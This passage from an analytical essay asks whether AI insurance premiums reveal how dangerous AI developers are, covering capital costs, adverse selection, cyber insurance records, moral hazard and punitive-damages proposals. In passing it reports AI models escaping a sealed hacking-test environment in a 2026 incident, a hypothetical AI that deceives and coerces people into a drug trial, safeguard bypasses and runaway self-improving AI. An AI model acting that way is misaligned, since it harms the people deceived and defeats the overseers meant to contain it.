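| 7% | 2.1% |
| 8% | 1.0% |
| 9% | Below zero |

A mistake of one percentage point in the cost of capital either doubles the estimate or produces an impossible one. The observer could try to estimate the cost of capital from the price of insurance against another kind of catastrophe. If an earthquake policy with a well-established 1% chance of a full claim costs 8.9% of its limit, the cost of capital is about 8%. But if investors want a higher return for covering AI because of its connection to the stock market, this method will make AI look more dangerous than it is.

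The formula also assumes that the insurer has no other business and can always pay. As with Trout's 6–10% estimate, the observer would have to allow for smaller claims and the rest of the loading.

Even with all this information, the 1-in-200 standard may make the premium an awkward measure of danger. If the probability of the shared flaw rises from 1% to 2%, premiums rise by only about 10%, since the insurer already holds nearly enough capital to pay every policy in full. But if the probability falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, the flaw becomes rarer than once in 200 years, so the standard no longer requires any capital for it and premiums fall from about $86 million to $4 million. Premiums would change less suddenly if insurers also prepared for rarer disasters, but they still wouldn't rise and fall in proportion to the danger.

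### Comparing developers

Someone who wants to use premiums to measure danger might reply that the level of a premium doesn't matter much. Even if nobody can tell whether $9 million is a lot to pay, a difference between two developers' premiums may be informative.

In a simple case, one insurer sells Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers discussed earlier, a policy each with a $100 million limit. It estimates that the annual chance of a full claim is 1% for Alder and 3% for Birch, and it holds enough capital to pay both policies in full. At a capital cost of 8%, Alder pays $8.9 million and Birch pays $10.8 million. If a hurricane raises the cost of capital to 12%, they pay $12.9 million and $14.6 million. Both premiums rise by about $4 million, but the gap between them stays at about $1.8 million. An observer who doesn't know the cost of capital can therefore still use the gap as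 a fairly good measure of the difference in danger.

Even to compare two developers, though, the observer needs to know how the insurer calculates its loading. Birch is three times as dangerous as Alder but pays only 21% more, so the ratio of their premiums understates the difference in danger. If the insurer instead added a loading in proportion to expected loss, Birch would pay three times as much as Alder. The ratio would then be correct, but the gap in dollars would exaggerate the difference in danger.

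AI companies probably do differ in ways that insurers could find. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied widely even though the models were similar in age and ability, and the companies' safeguards seem to explain much of the difference. An insurer could use a test like this to price copyright claims, but for catastrophes it would again have no losses to check its tests against.

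A fair comparison also requires the same insurer to quote for both policies at about the same time, with the same limit, deductible and exclusions. Both developers should allow similar testing, so that neither pays a larger surcharge for ambiguity. The two policies should also add equally to the insurer's accumulation risk, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

Suppose the insurer already covers businesses that would claim $1 billion if Alder's model failed, but no businesses that use Birch's. A policy for Alder would make the insurer's worst year worse, so the insurer needs another $99 million of capital and charges Alder $8.9 million. A failure at Birch would almost certainly come in a different year, when the $1 billion of capital the insurer already holds would be available. The insurer therefore needs no extra capital for Birch and may charge it only $3 million. Alder would then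 pay about three times as much as Birch, although Birch is three times as dangerous. More generally, developers with many customers would be most likely to face this surcharge, so their premiums would partly reflect their popularity.

Averaging quotes from several insurers would help because each has different customers, but the insurers may make the same mistakes. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that when several insurers use one foundation model in their own calculations, its errors can affect all of them. For example, the model might mistake a threatened lawsuit for one already filed. Insurers that buy from different vendors can still share these errors if the vendors all rely on the same underlying model. The paper also notes that insurers with different data and actuarial models may still reach different results.

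Comparing premiums also doesn't reveal dangers that all developers share. Suppose someone finds a way around safeguards that works on every model, and the annual chance of a claim rises from 1% to 3% for Alder and from 3% to 5% for Birch. The gap between their premiums doesn't change. That may not matter to a business choosing between the two models, but a regulator deciding whether frontier AI as a whole has become too dangerous would need to know the overall level of risk.

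## Whether insurers learn what AI developers know

The comparisons between Alder and Birch assumed that the insurer knew how dangerous each developer was. In practice, the insurer has to find out from people who may not want to tell it. The third premise is that people who know about hazards can make the price reflect what they know, and want to. Most of the evidence comes from cyber insurance, where insurers have faced a similar problem for more than twenty years.

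### Who knows, and why they keep quiet

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, almost all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry, and insurers and governments have very little. A developer's safety staff know which dangerous abilities a model showed in tests and which safeguards barely passed, but like the engineer at Birch, they usually can't share this with an insurer.

Security teams know how easily someone could steal a model, but they have a better reason for silence, because describing a weakness also helps thieves. Trout and colleagues point out that much AI data is less sensitive than cyber data. The rate at which a chatbot invents facts, for example, doesn't help attackers or expose personal details, so insurers could share it more easily. But a list of the questions about pathogens that get past a filter would be dangerous to share.

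Outside evaluators see only what the developer lets them see. Weil (2026) adds in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a developer creates a conflict of interest by picking its own auditor. An auditor known for giving insurers bad news might not get much more work.

Governments also run tests. Trout and colleagues report that the head of the US National Security Agency told senators that Anthropic's Mythos model, in a demonstration, broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A cyber underwriter would want to know which weaknesses the model used, but the agency can't reasonably publish them.

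Insurers also keep information from each other. Competition law lets them pool data on losses, but they don't always do so, since records of past claims are worth more to an insurer if its rivals don't have them. Several large cyber insurers set up a company to share data, CyberAcuView, but not until 2021.

Insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. CSIS considers this lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI.

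### Adverse selection with two developers

Suppose again that Alder has a 1% chance per year of a $100 million claim and Birch has a 3% chance, so their expected claims are $1 million and $3 million a year. Each developer knows its own risk, but the insurer can't tell which developer is riskier. Each developer would pay up to 1.5 times its expected claims for full cover, and the insurer adds no loading.

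If the insurer charges both Alder and Birch the average, $2 million, Alder refuses because it would pay at most $1.5 million. Only Birch buys, and the insurer expects to lose $1 million a year until it raises the price to $3 million. Alder goes uninsured, although it would have bought a policy at a fair price.

In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed that insurers can sometimes solve this problem by offering a choice of policies. Here the insurer could charge $3 million for full cover, or $400,000 for a policy with a $60 million deductible. The table shows how much each developer gains from each policy, which is the most it would pay for the policy minus the premium.

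| Policy | Premium | Alder's gain | Birch's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $3 million | –$1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $60 million deductible | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | $1.4 million |

Birch chooses full cover and Alder chooses the deductible. Neither has disclosed its risk, but anyone who sees their choices can tell that Alder is safer. Alder pays 1% of the amount insured and Birch pays 3%, so the prices now reflect a difference in risk that only the developers knew about.

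Insurers can learn from the choice of deductible only if Birch's managers know that Birch is riskier. If the engineer who found the fault hasn't told them, they'll choose the large deductible too. A rich developer might also choose a large deductible just because it can afford one. And insurers learn little from the choice about the worst disasters. If a developer fears a $20 billion loss, a $60 million deductible is 0.3% of it and will hardly affect which policy the developer buys.

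The market can also be unstable. Suppose nine of ten developers are like Alder and the tenth is Birch. An insurer can offer full cover for $1.2 million each. The nine safer developers would each gain $300,000, which is more than they gained from the policy with the large deductible, so all ten buy it. A rival then offers a policy with a $10 million deductible for $1 million. The nine switch because they each gain $350,000 from it, while Birch prefers to keep its full cover. The first insurer is left with only Birch, which pays $1.2 million but has expected claims of $3 million, so the insurer withdraws the policy. Birch moves to the rival, which then collects $10 million in premiums but expects to pay $10.8 million in claims. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that in cases like this no set of policies is stable. Premiums could keep changing even if no developer became more or less dangerous.

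### Voluntary audits

A safer developer can also prove its safety with an audit. Suppose five developers have expected claims of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million, and their customers require them all to have insurance. Without audits, each pays the average of $3 million. If audits are free and accurate, the safest developer gets one and pays $1 million. The average for the other four rises to $3.5 million, so the next safest gets an audit too. This continues until only the most dangerous developer has no audit, and the insurer can guess from this that its expected claims are the highest.

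But audits take up staff time, and a critical report may help someone sue the developer later. If an audit costs a developer $800,000 in total, the first three developers still get one. The fourth would pay $4.8 million with an audit, including the audit's cost, and $4.5 million without one, so it declines. The insurer then can't tell the two most dangerous developers apart.

The result is worse if there are no audits and insurance is optional. Suppose each developer would pay at most 10% more than its expected claims. At a premium of $3 million, the two safest developers drop out, and the premium rises to $4 million. The third then leaves, the premium rises to $4.5 million, and the fourth leaves. Only the most dangerous developer stays insured, at a premium of $5 million. Someone who took this for a typical premium would overestimate the industry's average risk by two-thirds, and would be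 wrong to assume that the uninsured developers were the reckless ones.

Trout and colleagues think that adverse selection is likely in AI insurance unless insurers work to prevent it. Two voice agents that give financial advice may look alike to an insurer, even if only one has good filters and a person who checks its advice. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge companies substantially less if they give evaluators deeper access.

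### What happened in cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Many people in government and business hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen and probably won't with AI insurance either.

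One reason was a lack of data. A California law of 2002 made companies report thefts of personal information, and many of the victims sued. Insurers began to cover the costs, and they had some data on these thefts. No law made companies report most other cyberattacks, so insurers struggled to find out how common those were. Attackers also kept changing their methods, which made old claims a poor guide to new ones.

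Insurers also had trouble judging their customers' security. They relied mainly on long questionnaires, which can miss important details. For example, a company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Technical inspections would reveal more, but Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and that insurers feared losing business to less demanding rivals.

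Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spends heavily on security may pay as much as a careless competitor of the same size. These premiums reveal almost nothing new about a company, since its revenue and industry are usually easy to look up.

Insurers have trouble learning even from their own claims. The lawyers they provide to customers sometimes keep investigators' findings secret, so an insurer may pay a claim after an attack without learning which safeguards the customer had in place.

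Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because experts don't agree on how to make it secure. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls. This finding may count against their view, because an insurer could learn a lot by asking about access controls, unless most of the companies without a breach lacked them too.

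They also accept that AI differs from cybersecurity in some ways. AI failures are often accidents, with no attacker who adapts to each new defence, and insurers may well learn to predict self-driving car crashes. But AI risk is spread across many types of policy, so insurers have fewer chances to build expertise in one place.

*AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on a security consultant's site, Shostack + Friends Blog, is even more pessimistic. It says cyber insurers generally have little idea what causes serious losses, and predicts that no customer will ever receive a payout from AI insurance. The record of cyber insurance doesn't support that prediction. Cyber insurers reporting to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, closed 9,941 claims with a payment and 28,555 without one in 2024, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity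 Insurance Market* (2025).

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham say AI insurance will probably repeat the success of cyber insurance, which they call a thriving business worth $16.5 billion in the US alone. That figure appears to be worldwide, since the NAIC puts US premiums at $9.1 billion in 2024. Either way, a market can grow large and profitable without insurers knowing much about individual customers.

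### Conditions and crude prices

Cristian Trout replies that insurers can influence customers without accurate prices, because they can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic safeguards. Many cyber insurers now require multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could similarly require defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Outsiders would then learn something about a company's safeguards from whether it had insurance, even if every insured company paid the same rate.

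The insurer still needs to know which safeguards work and whether customers use them. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and two colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company concede that insurers who can't model a technology's risks can't effectively encourage good behaviour.

Trout describes how cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the big cloud companies. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to get similar data from model providers, such as which model version a business uses and whether it has turned off the content filters. This could work well for a hospital that uses a frontier model. But if the customer is the frontier developer, the insurer would be asking the developer to report on its own behaviour.

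Trout also argues that crude prices can do some good. Suppose an insurer charges every developer $1 million for each 10 billion conversations with its models. If Birch grows from 50 billion conversations to 100 billion, its premium rises from $5 million to $10 million. This gives Birch a reason to grow more slowly, which Trout thinks is valuable because competition pushes AI companies to release products too fast and too widely. But Birch gets no discount for fixing its faulty safeguard, so an observer can't tell from the premium how careful Birch is.

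### NotPetya and ransomware

Trout argues that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well overall. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers' average loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, and premiums stayed stable until 2019.

NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022) puts premiums for 2017 at $1.89 billion. A loss ratio of 32.4% implies claims of about $610 million. Even if all of those claims came from NotPetya, some $2.4 billion of the attack's insured losses must have fallen on other kinds of policy, on foreign insurers or in later years. The drug company Merck, for example, fought its insurers until 2024 over a $1.4 billion claim under its property policies. The low loss ratio is therefore weak evidence of whether cyber insurers had priced an attack like NotPetya correctly.

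Ransomware was a better test because cyber insurers paid ransomware claims. The table shows NAIC's loss ratios alongside the average premium per policy.

| Year | Average loss ratio | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | $726 |
| 2018 | 35.3% | $677 |
| 2019 | 44.6% | $683 |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $685 |
| 2021 | 66.4% | $1,288 |

Between 2018 and 2020 the loss ratio nearly doubled, while the average premium rose by about 1%. The premium then rose by 88% in a single year. The increase for the same coverage was probably larger, because insurers often also cut limits to between $1 million and $3 million. Companies that paid ransoms in 2019 and 2020 knew about the problem, but premiums didn't reflect it until insurers had paid the claims.

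Trout blames the surge on COVID-19, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. On this view, insurers failed to foresee a pandemic but hadn't misjudged ordinary cyber risk. The pandemic probably did worsen the surge, but the loss ratio had already risen by nine percentage points in 2019.

Premiums have since moved the other way, falling by 2.3% among US insurers in 2024 even though the number of reported claims rose by almost 40%. The average claim may have cost less, since clients of the broker Aon paid ransoms that were 77% smaller on average. Insurers were also competing harder for business. Nobody could tell from the fall in premiums alone how much each factor mattered.

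### Skill, selection or luck?

Trout and colleagues find that the best-performing quarter of the twenty largest US cyber insurance groups consistently has loss ratios more than 20% below the market average. They infer that careful underwriting and helping customers with security reduce claims. If they're right, some insurers have learned things about their customers that others haven't.

The best quarter of any group will look good even if only luck separates its members. If twenty people each roll a die, the lowest five rolls will average much less than the expected 3.5, though no skill is involved. A better test of skill is whether the same insurers do well again.

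NAIC's tables for 2021 and 2024 suggest that many insurers with low loss ratios don't keep them. Of the five groups with the lowest loss ratios in 2021, only Hartford was still among the lowest five in 2024. Berkshire Hathaway went from the lowest to the third highest, while AXIS's loss ratio fell from 105% to 27%. Among the fifteen groups in both tables, the correlation between the 2021 and 2024 rankings is only about 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Leaving out Berkshire Hathaway raises it to 0.34, which could still easily be chance with so few groups.

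Judging insurers on two single years is harsh, because one large claim can spoil a good insurer's results. Berkshire Hathaway's cyber premiums in 2021 were only $71 million, so a $20 million claim would have added 28 percentage points to its loss ratio. Beazley, which Trout and colleagues praise for combining insurance with security services, had loss ratios of 39% in 2021 and 9% in 2024. The regulators' association, NAIC (2021), called the wide range between insurers "not unanticipated" in a market that was still developing.

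Selection may also explain some of the spread in loss ratios. An insurer can get a low ratio without much insight into any one customer's security, by choosing customers in safer industries or by selling excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit. In 2024, insurers closed 21 excess claims without payment for every one they paid.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers safer or turned careless companies away. The second explanation would also be encouraging for someone who wants to learn about danger from insurers, because an insurer has to recognise careless companies before refusing them. But careful companies may simply be more likely to buy insurance.

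### The AI incidents of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. The public didn't know about OpenAI's part during those five days, and OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened.

Suppose OpenAI had a liability policy that ran from January to December. The underwriter would have set the premium at least six months before the break-in, perhaps before the models involved existed. The premium would have stayed the same until the renewal in January 2027, more than five months after OpenAI's announcement. Anyone who followed the news would have known about the incident by then, and the new premium could at most add an estimate of what similar incidents might cost.

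A clause requiring OpenAI to report serious incidents within days would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after the company realised its own models were responsible. Continuous scanning probably wouldn't have helped, because an insurer that scans a company from the internet can't see inside a sealed test environment.

The January premium could still have reflected the weaknesses that made the break-in possible. An underwriter could have asked how OpenAI kept its models contained during hacking tests, who had checked the barriers, and how quickly staff would notice an escape. The security team presumably knew some of the answers. These questions look obvious now, but an underwriter who worried mainly about OpenAI's products might never have asked about its internal tests.

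Anthropic's Mythos model caused a similar problem for insurers of other companies. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company gave operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could fix their systems first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer that sold a hospital a one-year cyber policy in January set its price without knowing about any of this.

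Outside testing can give underwriters more useful information than news of an accident. An insurer could ask a developer to repeat the AI Security Institute's test for unauthorized actions before each renewal, then compare the results. But the institute published its August figures, so insurers had no advantage over regulators or journalists who read the same report.

### What reporting and audit laws would add

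The early history of cyber insurance suggests that reporting laws can help insurers. California required companies to disclose data thefts, and these became the first cyber risk that insurers covered widely. Congress didn't pass a broader law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff think that twenty years of cyberattack reports would have produced a stronger insurance market, and they want governments to start collecting reports of AI incidents now.

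California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large AI companies to report the risks of their models and the safeguards they use, and it protects whistleblowers. The engineer at Birch would therefore be safer telling the government about the fault she had found, but her report might never reach Birch's insurer.

The law also caps financial penalties at $1 million, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. In the earlier example, Birch saved $6 million a year in premiums by hiding its fault. Even if the law clearly required Birch to report the fault, the fine alone might not persuade it to.

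A law that covers only catastrophes would also produce very few reports, and insurers need to hear about smaller failures and near misses. Trout and colleagues suggest compulsory reporting of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous system for the rest, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymous reports would help insurers learn which failures are common, but wouldn't help them decide whether to charge Birch more than Alder.

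Pooled claims records can be very valuable. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study closed claims together and used them to develop better practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance, and deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Trout and colleagues see this as a model for AI. It could work for errors by tax agents or chatbots, which are frequent enough to study, but catastrophes won't produce enough closed claims.

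Compulsory audits would help insurers compare developers. In the earlier example of five developers, the two most dangerous avoided an audit and paid the same premium. If the law required all five to be audited and the insurer saw the auditor's findings, it could charge each a premium equal to its expected claims. If the insurer learned only that the three safest had passed and the other two had failed, it could set just two premiums, $2 million for those that passed and $4.5 million for those that failed.

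The choice of auditor would matter too. In one popular proposal, the government would license private organisations that compete to certify developers. Weil objects that developers would favour lenient certifiers. He would rather require liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. But cyber insurers also had money at stake, and many still settled for questionnaires.

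Insurers would also have to use incident reports carefully. Suppose one AI developer, Alder, reports 20 near misses in a year and another, Birch, reports five. Alder may be more dangerous, or it may simply monitor its models more closely. If the insurer adds $100,000 to the premium for every report, Alder pays $1.5 million more than Birch, which gives it a good reason to stop looking for near misses.

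## Moral hazard and the harm no policy pays for

A developer that stops looking for near misses to keep its premium down has responded to the price without becoming safer. Insurance can also weaken safety more directly, through moral hazard. Suppose Birch has a 3% chance per year of doing $100 million of harm, and better monitoring would cut that to 1% at a cost of $1 million a year. Without insurance, the monitoring saves Birch $2 million a year in expected damages, so it's worth the money. If Birch buys full cover at a fixed premium, it still pays for the monitoring, but the insurer gets the $2 million saving. Managers who care only about profit will then cancel the monitoring, which raises the annual chance of harm from 1% to 3%.

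### How insurers respond

An insurer that can see whether Birch uses the monitoring can charge $3 million without it and $1 million with it, ignoring loading. Birch then has as much reason to keep the monitoring as before. The insurer may need an inspection to check. If that adds $300,000 to the lower premium, Birch is still $700,000 a year better off with the monitoring. Some car insurers similarly record how their customers drive so they can set premiums accordingly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a US study in which safer drivers were more likely to agree to be recorded, and then became 30% safer still.

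A deductible works without inspection, but it has to be large. If Birch pays the first $10 million of a claim, the monitoring saves it only $200,000 a year. The monitoring pays for itself only if the deductible exceeds $50 million, half of the possible loss. Two legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argue that a deductible is just an absence of insurance. Trout grants they have a point, but replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour a lot, and cites a health insurance experiment.

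The insurer can also make monitoring a condition of the policy and refuse to pay if Birch has switched it off. This costs the insurer little, because it has to investigate only after an accident. But the threat is weakest for the worst accidents. If the damages would bankrupt Birch even with insurance, its owners lose nothing more when the insurer refuses to pay, and the victims lose the insurance money.

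Finally, the insurer can refuse to cover Birch at all, which matters if Birch's customers insist on insurance. Some insurers also pay for safety research. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

These remedies often fail. Trout cites a study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Insurers that cover directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent corporate wrongdoing, and those that cover discrimination claims mostly coach employers on how to avoid being sued.

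### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance reduces harm if insurers prevent more of it than moral hazard adds. Suppose Birch cancels its monitoring after buying cover, which raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, but the insurer requires a security measure that Birch had ignored. Halving the risk to 1.5% would still leave Birch more dangerous than it was without insurance, while cutting it by three-quarters, to 0.75%, would make Birch safer.

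This can happen only if Birch was neglecting something worthwhile before it bought insurance. Trout thinks frontier developers do neglect catastrophic risks. The developers are racing for market share, safety research also benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, and start-up founders tend to be overconfident. Managers may also stay only a few years, so they have little reason to spend money preventing a once-in-a-century accident. An annual premium turns part of that distant loss into a cost they have to pay now.

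Trout thinks insurers can add much less when the victims are the developer's own customers. A company whose chatbot invents facts loses business to a more reliable competitor, with or without insurance. If an epidemic kills people who aren't customers, the developer has none of their business to lose.

Insurers have short-term incentives too. An underwriter may sell too much cover this year and leave the claims to a successor. Regulators limit this by checking that insurers have enough capital to pay their claims, but they don't check whether the insurers' customers are careful.

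### Judgment-proof developers

The economist Steven Shavell and others have studied a problem that exists even without insurance. Let x be a developer's annual spending on safety, p(x) the resulting chance of a disaster, H the harm and A the developer's assets. Society would like the developer to choose the x that minimises:

x + p(x) × H

But the developer can't lose more than it has, so if it considers only its own costs, it minimises:

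x + p(x) × (the smaller of A and H)

When the harm H exceeds the developer's assets A, the developer is judgment-proof for the difference, meaning it cannot be made to pay it, and so it spends too little on safety. An insurer likewise has no financial reason to account for harm above its policy limit.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Its developer has $100 billion in assets and a liability policy with a $500 million limit. The developer is liable for all of the harm, and the policy pays its full limit.

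| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected loss per year | Saved per year by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| The developer's owners | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| The insurer | $500 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |

The insurer's expected loss is 0.05% of society's. If a safety measure would halve the risk for $200 million a year, society should want it, but the developer's owners would save only $50 million. The insurer could offer the developer a discount of $250,000, one eight-hundredth of the measure's cost.

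The developer has even less incentive to limit the size of a disaster than to prevent one. Reducing the possible harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save society $800 million a year in expectation, but $200 billion is still enough to use up the developer's assets and the whole policy, so neither the owners nor the insurer would save anything. Reddy, in an essay on nuclear insurance and AI, writes that once a company's possible liability exceeds what it can pay, extra safety spending no longer reduces its expected costs. This is true of measures that limit a disaster's size, but it is too strong a claim about prevention, since the owners in this example would still save $50 million by halving the risk.

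The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed a small effect in the other direction. If a disaster takes all of a company's money, whatever the company had spent on safety would otherwise have gone to victims. This makes safety slightly cheaper for the company's owners. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, it saves them a tenth of a cent per dollar spent on safety.

Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in environmental accidents, and says that compulsory insurance can help. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains little by insuring against damages it would never have to pay. But Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, even by combining policies. In the $1 trillion example, the insurer's annual saving from halving the risk would rise to $10 million with a $20 billion policy.

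Trout concludes that being judgment-proof isn't the main problem for the largest developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could survive a $20 billion claim. Such a claim looked far more dangerous in 2025 for start-ups such as Anthropic, whose annualized revenue Trout put at about $2 billion. By the end of July 2026 that figure had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, so Anthropic could probably raise the money more easily now. But Trout's conclusion doesn't hold for much larger claims, because every developer is judgment-proof against a loss of several trillion dollars.

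### Harm outside the policy

A higher limit wouldn't help with harm that never leads to a successful claim. Several kinds of harm from AI could be of this type.

Victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, its answers may be one of many steps leading to the first infection. Reddy thinks victims would need records of how the model was used, and a law that presumes the developer is responsible in some cases. Trout expects similar trouble when AI agents from many companies cause a crash together.

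Harm can also be spread too thinly. If a model costs ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but no one will sue over $20. Class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many people, solve this only when the victims have similar claims.

Courts often deny compensation for financial losses to people who suffered no injury or property damage and had no contract with whoever was at fault. If an AI agent damages a port's control system, the port's owner can sue for the repairs, but a factory that loses sales because its parts arrive late often can't, even if such losses make up most of the total.

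Criminals can't insure themselves against the harm they intend to do. A developer's insurer pays for a terrorist's attack only if a court holds the developer responsible for making it possible and no exclusion applies. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Developers may also expect the government to pay. After a disaster, it would send rescue workers, support victims and perhaps lend money to a company it considered vital to national security. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response but otherwise received little such help. The government might also respond to a disaster with harsh regulation instead of a rescue, which would give developers more reason to be careful.

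Even when a lawsuit succeeds, the damages can undervalue a death. In *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Daniel Filan (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that US damages for a death don't include the value of the person's life to that person. US regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, a $10 billion policy, which Weil believes is about the largest available, would cover 1,000 deaths.

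Nobody can be compensated for human extinction, because no claimant, court or insurer would be left. Suppose an insurer promised to pay $1 trillion if a model killed everyone. It would never have to pay, so its expected claims would be zero, and competition could push the premium close to zero even if extinction were likely. A greater risk of extinction would also reduce the insurer's expected claims on its other policies, since nobody would be left to file them. Some people have proposed contracts that pay before the disaster instead.

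Weil describes a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, which exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion. The company's owners would still gain from taking the risk, because they can lose only their own lives and money.

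### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. His proposal is to charge developers for that risk earlier. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will take enough care only if they expect to pay for all the harm they risk.
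2. Courts can't collect the money after the worst disasters, so they have to collect it after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse.
3. In those cases, courts should add punitive damages to the victims' compensation, based on the expected cost of the disasters that didn't happen.
4. Developers who foresee this will reduce the risk in advance.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. The developer was lucky that the system's faults showed up in such a limited way.

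Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* gives a formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters that courts couldn't compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of those disasters. It is 1 if halving the chance of the injury also halves the chance of disaster, and 0.2 if halving the chance of the injury cuts the chance of disaster by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P over all the injuries that courts could compensate. C_P is the victim's compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts could compensate.

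Suppose N is $1 billion, as in the $1 trillion example, C_T is $50 million, and the last ratio is 1. If the drug trial does $50 million of harm, including $1 million to one patient, that patient receives $20 million in punitive damages, and all the patients together receive $1 billion.

The post is unclear about whether C_T is expected or actual harm. It defines C_T as expected harm, but suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm that actually happened. The choice changes how much a developer expects to pay. If courts used actual harm, a developer would owe $1 billion after an accident like the drug trial. If that accident had a 10% chance of happening, the developer's expected payment would be $100 million, a tenth of what Weil intends. If courts instead used the expected harm of $5 million, the total award would be $10 billion and the expected payment would be the full $1 billion.

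N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a disaster and estimate, for each one, whether the model is capable of it, whether it would do it, and how much harm would follow. Juries would then ask what a reasonable developer should have believed when it released the model. Weil told Filan that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they don't err systematically in one direction.

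But random errors do matter when an award can bankrupt the developer. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $19 billion. The average award is right, but a developer with $10 billion pays either $1 billion or its entire $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion.

The law is another obstacle. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be acceptable. The smaller of the two totals in the drug example is 20 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change the recklessness rule. State legislatures could change it, but the constitutional limit would remain. Some states, including California and New York, also generally forbid insurers to pay punitive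 damages. In those states, punitive damages would give developers a reason to be careful but wouldn't affect their premiums.

To prove negligence, victims usually have to name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, which is difficult if nobody knows how to make the model safe. Weil therefore wants strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for AI systems with unpredictable abilities and goals that nobody can control. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, lists three parts of his plan: strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect.

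### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that people lose control of it. Hanson argues that if owners had to pay more for accidents that came closer to this outcome, their efforts to avoid those accidents would also help prevent foom itself. He favours strict liability because courts can't easily judge how much care is enough, as with dynamite or pet tigers. He adds punitive damages because much of the harm might otherwise go unpunished.

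Hanson's formula for the total damages is:

D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

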